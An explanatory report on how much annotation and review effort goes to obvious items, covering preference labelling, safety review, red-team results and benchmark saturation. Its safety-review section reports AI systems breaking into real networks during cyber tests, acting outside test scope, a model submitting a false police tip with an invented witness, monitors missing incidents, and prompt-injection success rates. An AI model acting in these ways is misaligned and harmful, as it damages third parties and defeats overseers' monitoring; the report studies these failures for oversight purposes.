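These are ratings of single items, not choices between two responses, and comparing two texts may be easier than giving one a number. They still show that a simple comparison doesn't always have an obvious answer. Two one-line greetings take seconds to read, but if annotators have no reason to prefer one to the other, they are an equivalent pair. A developer who filtered out only the long and difficult comparisons would keep all such pairs.

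### From labels to hours

If 40% of labels were obvious and took one minute each, while the rest took five, annotators would spend 40 minutes of every 100 labels on the obvious ones and 300 minutes on the others, so the obvious labels would take up 12% of the time. The numbers are invented, but 40% is at the top of the range from HelpSteer2-Preference, so the example does not understate how common obvious labels are. The result depends mainly on the assumption that obvious pairs are five times as fast to label.

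Difficult comparisons can be slow. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, to choose between two responses, excluding unusually long times. They read a source document and two long answers to a question designed to be challenging. Their agreement was only moderate (kappa of 0.47), so few of these pairs can have been obvious.

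In the same study, annotators who also marked the passages they liked and disliked, and gave reasons, took 455 seconds, only 36 seconds more. They marked about ten passages per pair. Annotators therefore seem to have spent most of the seven minutes on the reading and thinking that the comparison required anyway.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a labelling process with separate rules for different kinds of task. Annotators had to use a search engine when a comparison depended on facts, and had to get a language model to run the code when it depended on whether a program worked. Requiring a search slows down every factual comparison, including those in which the annotator could already see which answer was wrong.

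Some annotation work takes as long for an obvious pair as for a hard one. Meta's annotators wrote the prompt before they saw any responses, so they spent that time even if the pair turned out to be easy. For HelpSteer2, annotators scored both responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose a winner and wrote a justification. If work like this adds two minutes to every label in the example, an obvious pair takes three minutes and any other pair takes seven. The obvious labels' share of the time then rises from 12% to 22%.

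Psychologists have good reasons to expect people to choose faster when their preference is stronger. In a standard account called the drift-diffusion model, a person gathers evidence until it favours one option by a set amount. The bigger the difference in value between the options, the faster the evidence builds up. Kaufmann and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose between foods faster when they had a stronger preference, but those choices required no reading, unlike comparisons of written AI responses.

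MultiPref makes it possible to test this on language model responses, because it includes the time each annotation took. Kaufmann and colleagues compared those times with how strongly the four annotators agreed on a winner. The overall correlation was −0.05, where 0 means no relationship and −1 would mean that pairs with more agreement always took less time. Within a single annotator's times, the correlation was typically −0.08. Annotation time correlated much more strongly with text length, at 0.47.

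They also tested whether these times could help train a reward model, by treating faster choices as stronger preferences. The resulting model scored 47.2% on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. Assigning preference strength at random scored 47.7%, and ignoring strength scored 52.6%. Using agreement between annotators as the measure of strength raised the score to 55.6%. In this dataset, a fast label was not a useful sign of a strong preference.

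Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that MultiPref's extra questions hid the effect, since annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several separate qualities and explain their choice. That is a good reason not to conclude that people decide obvious comparisons slowly. But the extra questions still count toward a budget in hours, because the developer pays for that time too. On this evidence, annotators spent almost as much time on pairs they agreed on as on pairs they disputed. Agreement is an imperfect measure of obviousness, and the data could still include a small group of very quick pairs. But if obvious pairs generally took a fifth of the time, the correlation would probably be stronger.

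The table shows how much the answer depends on the difference in speed. The percentages in the first column come from the range of estimates above, and the other figures are calculated from them.

| Obvious share of labels | Share of hours if all pairs take equally long | If other pairs take twice as long | If other pairs take five times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 8% | 3% |
| 25% | 25% | 14% | 6% |
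| 40% | 40% | 25% | 12% |

The middle columns are more plausible than the last one for a project like MultiPref, which has long texts and several questions per pair. Annotators could label obvious pairs much faster than the rest in a project that asks for a single click on short responses.

The share of money spent on obvious labels depends on whether the developer pays by the hour or by the label. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid participants $14 an hour for a task of about 30 minutes, or roughly $0.74 for each usable judgement, including the time participants spent describing themselves and their recent experiences. At the same hourly rate, a one-minute label costs $0.23 and a seven-minute comparison like those in CH-Wang's study costs $1.63. A vendor with a flat price per label would charge the same for both. Lambert gives $500,000 as the figure for a smaller vendor deal. Under a contract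 of that size, the obvious labels in the one-minute and five-minute example would cost about $59,000 if the developer paid by the hour and $200,000 if it paid by the label.

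## How much red-team and safety review is routine

Most of what safety reviewers look at turns out to be fine. A reviewer checking logs for rule-breaking might record "no problem" hundreds of times in a row, whereas either response may win when annotators compare two chat responses. The share of routine items, meaning those that get the usual harmless verdict, can therefore be far higher than the 15% to 40% of chat labels that seem obvious. But a routine verdict can still be hard to reach, because a reviewer may need an hour with a long log to establish that nothing went wrong.

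### From transcript to verdict

Items for review come from red-team attacks, evaluations and ordinary use. An automated filter scores each item or flags the ones that show signs of trouble. People read some of the flagged items, and perhaps a few of the others. Someone then records a verdict, often with a severity score, and the developer uses it to fix the model or report an incident.

An automated filter can act before a person reads anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also runs automated monitors over the transcripts of finished tests.

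Models can do the grading too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a review of sessions that a safety pipeline had flagged in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A model graded each session for harm from 0 to 10, where 0 was a reversible change to a scratch file and 10 was irreversible damage to a whole company. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, because deleting a database is different if the user requested it.

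The share of routine items depends on the stage of this process. Nearly all incoming items may be harmless, but the ones that reach a person have already been flagged by a filter as potentially harmful.

### Rare problems and false alarms

Prevalence is the share of all items that contain a real problem. Recall is the share of those items that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that contain a real problem. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags.

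Suppose 10,000 transcripts contain 20 real problems, and a filter catches 90% of problems and wrongly flags 2% of harmless transcripts. The filter catches 18 of the 20 problems and wrongly flags about 200 harmless transcripts. Reviewers therefore receive about 218 transcripts, 18 of which contain real problems, so precision is 8%. If each transcript takes ten minutes to read, reviewers spend about 36 hours, 33 of them on false alarms.

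The same filter does much better when problems are common. All the figures below are calculated, for 10,000 transcripts in each row.

| Real problems | Problems caught | False alarms | Precision | Problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 200 | 8% | 2 |
| 200 | 180 | 196 | 48% | 20 |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 160 | 92% | 200 |

The filter is useful even when its precision is low. In the first row, a verdict on a random transcript has an entropy of about 0.02 bits, because the answer is almost certainly "no problem". A verdict on a flagged transcript has about 0.41 bits, roughly 20 times as much. Reviewers still find nothing wrong in eleven of every twelve flagged transcripts, though, and psychologists have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare.

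Recall is much harder to measure than precision. Reviewers learn the precision by reading what the filter flags, but the two missed problems are among 9,782 unflagged transcripts. If reviewers read 100 of those at random, they would have about a 2% chance of finding at least one. The missed problems are also unlikely to be a random tenth of all the problems, because a filter tends to miss those that look innocent. The problems it flags may therefore be the easier ones.

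### Red-team attempts

Red-teamers try to cause problems, so problems should be more common in their attempts than in ordinary use, but most attempts on recent models can still fail. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and counted an attack as successful if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user. The percentages in the table come from Anthropic's post, and the counts for GPT-5.6 Sol are inferred from them.

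| Model and setting | Successful attacks | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0 of 720 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review mode | 42 of 720 (5.83%) | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access mode | 137 of 720 (19.03%) | 81% |

In auto mode and Auto-review, an automated check replaces the user's approval, while Full Access has no such check. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the middle row may be out of date. The true success rate for the first row could still be above zero. A rate of 0.4% would produce no successes in 720 independent attempts about one time in twenty, and the uncertainty is greater here because the attempts were repeats of only 72 scenarios.

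Other tests can turn up problems much more often. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. A reviewer who assumed that every run was routine would have been wrong about those nine. The number of runs was small and the setting was unusually permissive, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

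It can take time to judge whether an attack failed. A program can score a test if success leaves a clear trace, such as a planted password arriving at the attacker's address. Otherwise, a reviewer has to work out what happened. A model might refuse in its first sentence but supply the forbidden material later. It might agree to help but give instructions that only a specialist would recognise as useless. An agent might do nothing harmful only because a web page failed to load, which doesn't show that it would have resisted the attack.

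A single transcript can make a model's judgement look better than it is. On September 9, 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. But when Anthropic's researchers re-ran the model from points along the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs.

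The incidents were hard to judge even after they had been identified, and Anthropic revised its own verdict on them. Each run contained roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model. In July, the company called the incidents closer to operational failures, partly because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September, its researchers had examined the reasoning more closely, re-run the models with edited evidence, and studied the models' internal activity. They concluded that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task.

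### Shares of flagged transcripts

The same assessment describes one of the largest scans for which figures are public. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

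Those four incidents comprised seven runs, or about one in 1.3 million flagged transcripts and one in 69 million overall. The first stage looked for internet access, which is often harmless, so 1.9% is not a false-alarm rate. The remaining transcripts may still contain less serious problems, because the search was for incidents of similar or worse severity. Claude did the second-stage review, so the 9.2 million can't be converted into hours of human work.

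An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the incidents. Anthropic had used an automated search to select transcripts that might involve internet access, and the search missed a set that did. The fourth incident, from January 2026, was in that set, so reading the selected transcripts more carefully would not have found it. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems.

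Other monitoring figures are also tiny. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates of under 0.01% of completions (single model outputs) for circumventing restrictions and under 0.0002% for clearly dishonest behaviour. These rates count only the cases that monitors caught. At those rates, a person reading completions at random would need to read more than 10,000 on average to find one case of circumvention, and more than 500,000 to find one of clear dishonesty.

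Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors missed the incident the company considered most worrying, which involved Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

Anthropic's review of Claude Code sessions comes closer to measuring how often a flag points to something serious. Among flagged sessions from May and June 2026 in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that scored 7 or more for severity, where 7 corresponds to deleting rows from a live database. The share was 2.4% for flagged sessions in auto mode. So at least 93% of flagged sessions in each group contained no serious unrequested harm, though some will have contained milder harm. The sessions came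 only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded them, so the figures don't measure what human reviewers saw.

The gap between 6.3% and 2.4% also depends on what the pipeline flags. If it flags harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, a smaller share of the flagged auto-mode sessions will involve serious harm, even if auto mode is no safer. A proper comparison requires the number of harmful sessions out of all sessions in each mode.

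### False alarms in an automated check

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier post from Anthropic, gives false-alarm rates for the classifier itself. Auto mode allows some actions automatically, such as reading files, and checks riskier ones in two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the case before deciding.

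On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The second stage's extra reasoning also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the first stage missed 6.6%, and the two stages together missed 17%.

The post doesn't report the classifier's precision in normal use, which depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 actions would include ten dangerous ones. The first stage would flag about 860 actions, nine of them dangerous. The second stage would leave about 48 flagged, eight of them dangerous. This would raise precision from 1% to 17%, but the classifier would miss about one more dangerous action.

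Most of these false alarms don't take up a person's time. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually tries another approach, and it asks the user to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Even if each harmless action has only a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, a session with 26 such actions has about a 10% chance of at least one. The payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included a block, which the August post presents as evidence that the classifier is effective. That may be right, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure.

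Results also vary with what is being tested. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test in which researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich varied how specific the instructions were, how risky the task was and how much it could affect. Claude took 253 actions on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches (parallel versions of a codebase). Another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human checking.

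| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees | – | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | – |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| 253 actions in the outside test | 81% (115 of 142) | 19.8% (22 of 111) |

In the outside test, the false-alarm rate was about 50 times as high as on employees' actions. Precision was still 55% (27 of the 49 blocked actions were dangerous) because more than half of all the actions in the test were dangerous.

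The 52 real cases probably make the classifier look better than it is. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

Some of these verdicts are hard for people too. In most of the misses that Anthropic's staff examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's shared history. Someone reading the log later can see the request and the command, but may have to ask the user what they meant.

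### Permission requests

Outside auto mode, Claude Code asks users to approve many actions before it takes them. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to the August post, up from 93% in the earlier post. Neither post explains the rise, which could reflect better models, less attentive users or a change in how Anthropic counted.

The 97% figure covers only the requests that users still see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. The figure therefore leaves out many routine actions and possibly some dangerous ones.

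The high approval rate alone can't show that many users click through without reading, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests are dangerous and that users refuse only requests they recognise as dangerous. The approval rate will then range from 99.9%, if users catch every dangerous request, to 100%, if they catch none. Real users also refuse safe requests, for instance when they prefer a different approach, and those refusals could easily hide such a small difference.

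Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, which suggests that they read some requests closely. But a developer might reject a safe plan because they disagree with how it does the job, for example if it uses the wrong library, so the gap between 39% and 3% only partly reflects how closely users read.

Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, it changed the text of one request to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Of the 116 it allowed, testers had refused six and approved 110.

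The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. They also had none of their own code to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Still, most of them approved a command that was meant to be plainly dangerous, so people can get even an obvious request wrong if they don't read it.

The study compares auto mode with people who click through requests while doing other work. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

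### A false tip to the police

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed several cases of Claude taking unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on an outside server, reached restricted data and submitted a sensitive form. Some of the cases involved US government websites. The company judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact".

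One of them began on July 18 during an ordinary task, as Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted a tip through the page's form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which Claude recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

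The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) states that Anthropic found the cases during a review of model activity that began in July. According to TechCrunch, as cited by Bot Mutiny, the company discovered the false tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it. Anthropic told the police on October 7 or 8, depending on the account. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

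These dates show how long the tip went undetected, but not how many transcripts people read in the meantime or whether anyone had looked at this one and approved it. Calculating a rate from a list of incidents also requires the total number of runs.

A reviewer checking the transcript against the rules might not have noticed a problem. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. It had not prohibited submitting forms, and Claude left the name and contact fields blank. The reviewer had to read the message itself to see that Claude had invented a witness.

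## How many evaluation items no longer separate models

Safety reviewers have to judge each new transcript, but many evaluations need people only at the start. A specialist writes a question and checks the answer, then a program or an AI judge grades every response. If the question later becomes too easy for models, running it again wastes computing time but no human labels. On sites like Arena, people judge the responses every time, so even comparisons that reveal nothing new use up labels.

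*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail about a machine-graded test to estimate some of the human hours. Four people answered each of 315 candidate questions, typically in about a minute and a half, which comes to roughly 32 hours. Writing, marking and auditing the questions took additional time. Google's Gemini then graded 3,264 answers from each model in the test. At 30 seconds per answer, a person would have needed 27 hours per model.

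Machine-graded tests can still take a lot of computing time. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) needed 775 GPU hours to run one mid-sized model on 18 benchmarks of questions about images. Removing easy items from such a test saves computing and waiting time but almost no human labeling.

### How much an item reveals

Exam designers use item response theory to work out how much each question reveals about the people who answer it. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply a common version of it to language models. Each model has an ability θ, and each item has a difficulty b and a discrimination a:

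P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing it. Discrimination controls how steeply that chance rises with ability. Researchers estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination from a table of which earlier models passed it.

If p is a model's chance of passing an item and a is the item's discrimination, the item's information about the model's ability is a²p(1−p). This is the Fisher information again, with an extra factor of a² for discrimination. An item that a model passes half the time has information of 0.25a², and one that it passes 98% of the time has 0.0196a². With equal discrimination, the easy item carries about one thirteenth as much information. Because discrimination is squared, the easy item would match the other if its discrimination were about 3.6 times as high.

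Items that barely separate strong models from weak ones are often flawed. If the answer key is wrong, for example, strong models may fail as often as weak ones. Hofmann and colleagues found that random samples of 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average. When they instead chose questions by how informative each was about a model's ability, the average fell to 0.01.

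Because p depends on the model, the same item can be useless for one model and informative for another. In a simulated training run on a test of common sense, the most informative items were very easy at the start and very hard at the end. An item that every leading model passes may still separate the small models that run on phones.

### Benchmarks near their ceiling

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models score near the highest level any model has reached and too close together to tell apart reliably. It found that 29 of 60 text benchmarks were saturated. Older benchmarks were more often saturated, and keeping the test questions private made little difference.

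The count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues measured noise. They compared the gap between first and fifth place with the uncertainty in the scores. To stop large benchmarks from dominating the results, they calculated that uncertainty as if each benchmark had only the square root of its real number of items. Suppose the first and fifth models score 90% and 88% on 10,000 items. This benchmark gets a saturation score of 0.82 out of 1, which counts as high. With all 10,000 items in the formula, it would get practically zero. When the researchers tried the full item counts, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed little.

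Yuan and colleagues ran 12 models on 23,250 questions from the 18 image benchmarks, and the models' average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of the questions. A question above that cutoff can still separate models, because the average is 92% when eleven models always answer correctly and one always fails. Models could also answer many of the questions without seeing the image. On one benchmark of science diagrams, they got 66.7% right from the text alone.

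The researchers removed these two kinds of question and some faulty ones, which left 7,262 questions, or 31.2% of the original pool. The smaller set ranked 27 models in nearly the same order as the full pool, with a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and scored from about 25% to 67% on the remaining questions. Preserving the order of such different models is easier than separating two close competitors.

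Items that every model fails, like items that every model passes, don't separate the models. All 12 models failed 695 of the questions on every attempt, and people who checked these questions found that 27.8% were defective. Some had wrong answer keys, while others were ambiguous or had answers that the grading program couldn't recognise. Checking such questions takes a little human time and improves a machine-graded benchmark for every later run.

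### Tests of reward models

By 2025, the best reward models scored above 95% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. Wang and colleagues, who built HelpSteer3, considered it no longer relevant for the strongest reward models. They cited the lack of room for improvement and pointed out that GPT-4 had decided which response was better for some of the harder prompts, which favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's choices. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse chatbots when used in training.

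*RewardBench 2* (2025), designed to be harder than RewardBench, reports that models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Some of that drop may come from the format rather than from harder pairs, because most of its 1,865 items ask for the best of four responses. If its errors are independent, a reward model that picks the correct response over any one wrong response 90% of the time will pick it over all three only 73% of the time.

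RM-Bench has 1,327 items, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes it as a test of whether reward models detect subtle differences in content when length and formatting might be misleading. Each item has easy, normal and hard versions. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces the scores below for four sizes of reward model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 family.

| Size (parameters) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
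|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 93.0% | 83.4% | 59.7% |
| 4 billion | 92.1% | 84.7% | 67.9% |
| 8 billion | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

The four models score almost the same on the easy comparisons, and the second smallest scores highest. On the hard comparisons, they rank in order of size, with 15 points between the smallest and the largest.

More recent scores on RM-Bench also seem to be approaching the maximum. In a June 2026 comparison, *Skill-RM* (2026) lists a top score of 92.8% on RM-Bench, from another Skywork model, and 85.0% on RewardBench 2.

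### Replacing a benchmark with a small part of it

If many items are redundant, a small subset should reproduce the full benchmark's results. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on this idea and reports that fewer than 20% of the items in several popular benchmarks, including MMLU, can give results close to those of the full set.

Two early methods, tinyBenchmarks and metabench, used item response theory to pick a fixed set of items. tinyBenchmarks picked 100 per benchmark, and metabench picked an average of 143. Fluid Benchmarking, a method by Hofmann and colleagues, picks items one at a time. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the most informative item for that level. Hofmann and colleagues tested how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that measured a similar skill.

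| Method | Items per benchmark | Average error in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage correct | 100 | 16.9 places |
| Random items, percentage correct | 500 | 9.1 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | 9.8 |
| metabench | 143 | 8.7 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10 | 10.1 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 50 | 8.8 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 100 | 8.7 |

Fluid Benchmarking's 50 chosen items did slightly better than 500 random ones, but most of the improvement came from the scoring. With 100 random items, Hofmann and colleagues reduced the error from 16.9 places to 10.6 by replacing the percentage correct with an estimate of ability. Choosing the items as well reduced it only to 8.7. The choice of items mattered more for consistency, making scores vary much less between stages of training. The tests used six fairly small models during their initial training, so the gains may differ for finished chatbots.

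*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) tested similar methods on a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's benchmark had 519 questions, was graded automatically, and took about three hours to run. A random sample of 200 questions estimated the full pass rate with an average error of 1.79 percentage points. A fixed set of 200 spread evenly across levels of difficulty reduced the error to 1.40 points, and choosing each question based on earlier answers reduced it to 1.03. The team adopted the fixed set anyway, because it was simpler to run and let developers compare versions of the agent on the same questions.

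*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that choosing items by how informative they are did not reliably beat choosing them at random when using subsets of various sizes to recover a full benchmark's ranking of models. Random subsets did well because the task was fairly easy. The test also took its "correct" ranking from the same statistical model that scored the subsets.

The raw percentage correct on selected items can also be misleading. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that selected subsets of a multilingual MMLU overstated models' accuracy by 8 points on average. She and Lin avoided this by using item response theory to predict results on the questions they skipped.

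### When people judge every comparison

Arena's users write their own prompts, so the site can't choose the questions, but it can choose which two models answer. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the site when it had about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. The site paired evenly matched models more often because their results were harder to predict.

Chiang and colleagues also designed a rule for choosing which two models to compare. The probability of choosing a pair is proportional to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about their win rate, so pairs with few votes or unpredictable results come up more often. They tested the rule on simulated votes, using scores estimated from 213,576 real votes.

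| Goal | Votes with random pairing | Votes with the rule | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rates between models, to a set precision | 6,800 | 4,400 | 35% |
| Overall scores, to a set precision | 17,200 | 16,400 | 5% |

The rule was designed for win rates, which may explain why it helped so little with scores. The Bradley–Terry model also links all the scores, so even a vote on a lopsided match helps place both models relative to the rest.

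Two models can be close overall and still produce many obvious comparisons. Chiang and colleagues had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on Python game programming but only 53% of the time on film recommendations. Even when one model is much stronger, some comparisons can be hard to judge. Two experts spent three to five minutes on each comparison between GPT-4 Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13b, checking facts online, and still disagreed on about one in ten.

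Ties also use up labels, and about a quarter of the labels in MultiPref are ties. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) tried to predict ties before asking annotators. For each prompt, they compared the probabilities that two models assigned to the words of their own answers. They then gave annotators the prompts with the biggest differences first.

In the first fifth of the list, this reduced ties by 54.6% between two sizes of Flan-T5, an early Google model, and by 22.4% between two sizes of another model, Dolly. Between Flan-T5 and Dolly, the same measure increased ties by 1.4%, and an alternative measure reduced them by only 9.9%. Models from different families already tied less often, so there were fewer ties to remove.

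Boubdir and colleagues also report that their ordering identified the better model sooner. That is useful evidence in the case of Flan-T5, but finding the winner early matters little for the two Dolly models because they finished less than six points apart on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. With a gap that small, the better model should win only about 50.8% of the time.

Leaving out ties can make one model look much better than it is. Suppose model A wins 30 of 100 comparisons, model B wins 10, and 60 are ties. A developer who shows annotators only the 40 decisive comparisons will see A win 75% of them, although most users would notice no difference. Boubdir and colleagues warn of this kind of bias and recommend using their method to decide what to label first, not to discard prompts.

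Newer methods focus on when to stop testing. Ling and colleagues describe some that end a test once the winner is clear, and others that drop weak models early and use the remaining comparisons on likely winners. These methods save the most comparisons when the models are far apart, and may still need almost the full set when two models are close.

### Reasons to keep easy items

Humanity's First Exam consists of questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions come in groups of four similar ones. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used six tries at each question to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

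If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would get all 16 tries right only 61% of the time. The actual figure was higher because the errors were concentrated on particular questions. Averaged across all models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

Requiring consistency also moves the models' scores further apart. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. The margin of error on that gap also grows, from about 3 points to about 9 if the two scores are treated as independent. The gap is therefore more than four times as wide, but only about one and a half times as large relative to its margin of error. An AI judge did the grading, so the extra tries used no human labels.

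Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so these are not typical easy items. Even so, they show that a developer can't assume models will pass whatever people find obvious. Across 19 question categories, those that people found easier tended to be harder for models (a correlation of −0.64). People made the most mistakes on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models struggled to count objects and read text in images.

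Failures on easy questions also need checking, because when a strong model fails one, the question itself may be at fault. After people had confirmed that 251 groups of questions were easy, an audit removed 115 of the groups for faults such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or unreliable grading.

Even items that every model passes can be informative if someone looks at how the models solved them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had an AI judge compare transcripts of correct solutions to items that the best earlier models had all solved, then used the comparisons to predict how newer models would do on harder items. The error was 5.3 times smaller than it would have been if every new model were assumed to be as able as the average earlier one. But in maths and science, the method was no better than this assumption in four of ten periods. It also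 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and solved problems in a new way.

Easy items help catch regressions, where an update makes a model worse at something it could already do. Suppose a model passes 98% of easy items, and an update lowers this to 90%. On 100 such items, the old model would fail ten or more by chance less than once in 10,000 runs, so the developer would notice the drop. A model that normally passes half of 100 harder items would score 42 or lower by chance about once in 15 runs. This is consistent with the information formula, because falling from 98% to 90% takes a much larger loss of ability than falling from 50% to 42%.

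*Patterning in Practice* retrained a reward model to reduce its biases. The model's score on the hard part of RM-Bench rose from 42.4% to 52.6%, but its score on the easy part fell from 87.6% to 82.0%. A developer who had kept only the hard comparisons would have missed that drop.

She and Lin tested whether developers can skip questions whose results have stopped changing and reuse the old results. Under the strictest rule, they skipped a question only if the agent had always passed or always failed it over the previous week. This rule skipped only 18% of questions on average, and the estimated pass rate was still off by 0.81 points. Running a random 77% of the questions gave a smaller error, 0.69 points, with fewer questions. Reusing results hardly affected the ranking of different versions of the agent, so it is safer for choosing between versions than for tracking how good the agent is.

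She and Lin recommend running the full benchmark periodically to check the estimates from smaller sets. They measured errors in scores and rankings but did not test how often a smaller set would miss a regression.

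## Whether obvious pairs help or hurt training

If a model can already predict how a person will choose, the person's label should teach it very little, so a developer should pay for closer comparisons instead. Some developers have instead trained on clear preferences and discarded the close ones. Experiments support each policy, but most of them use AI judges in place of human annotators, so their results may not carry over to human labels.

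### How Meta used clear preferences

Touvron and colleagues wrote that a reward model's accuracy on pairs of clearly different responses mattered most for improving Llama 2's chat model. For Llama 3, Meta's annotators rated the strength of each preference on four levels, from "significantly better" to "marginally better", and Meta trained both the reward model and the chat model only on pairs with the top two ratings.

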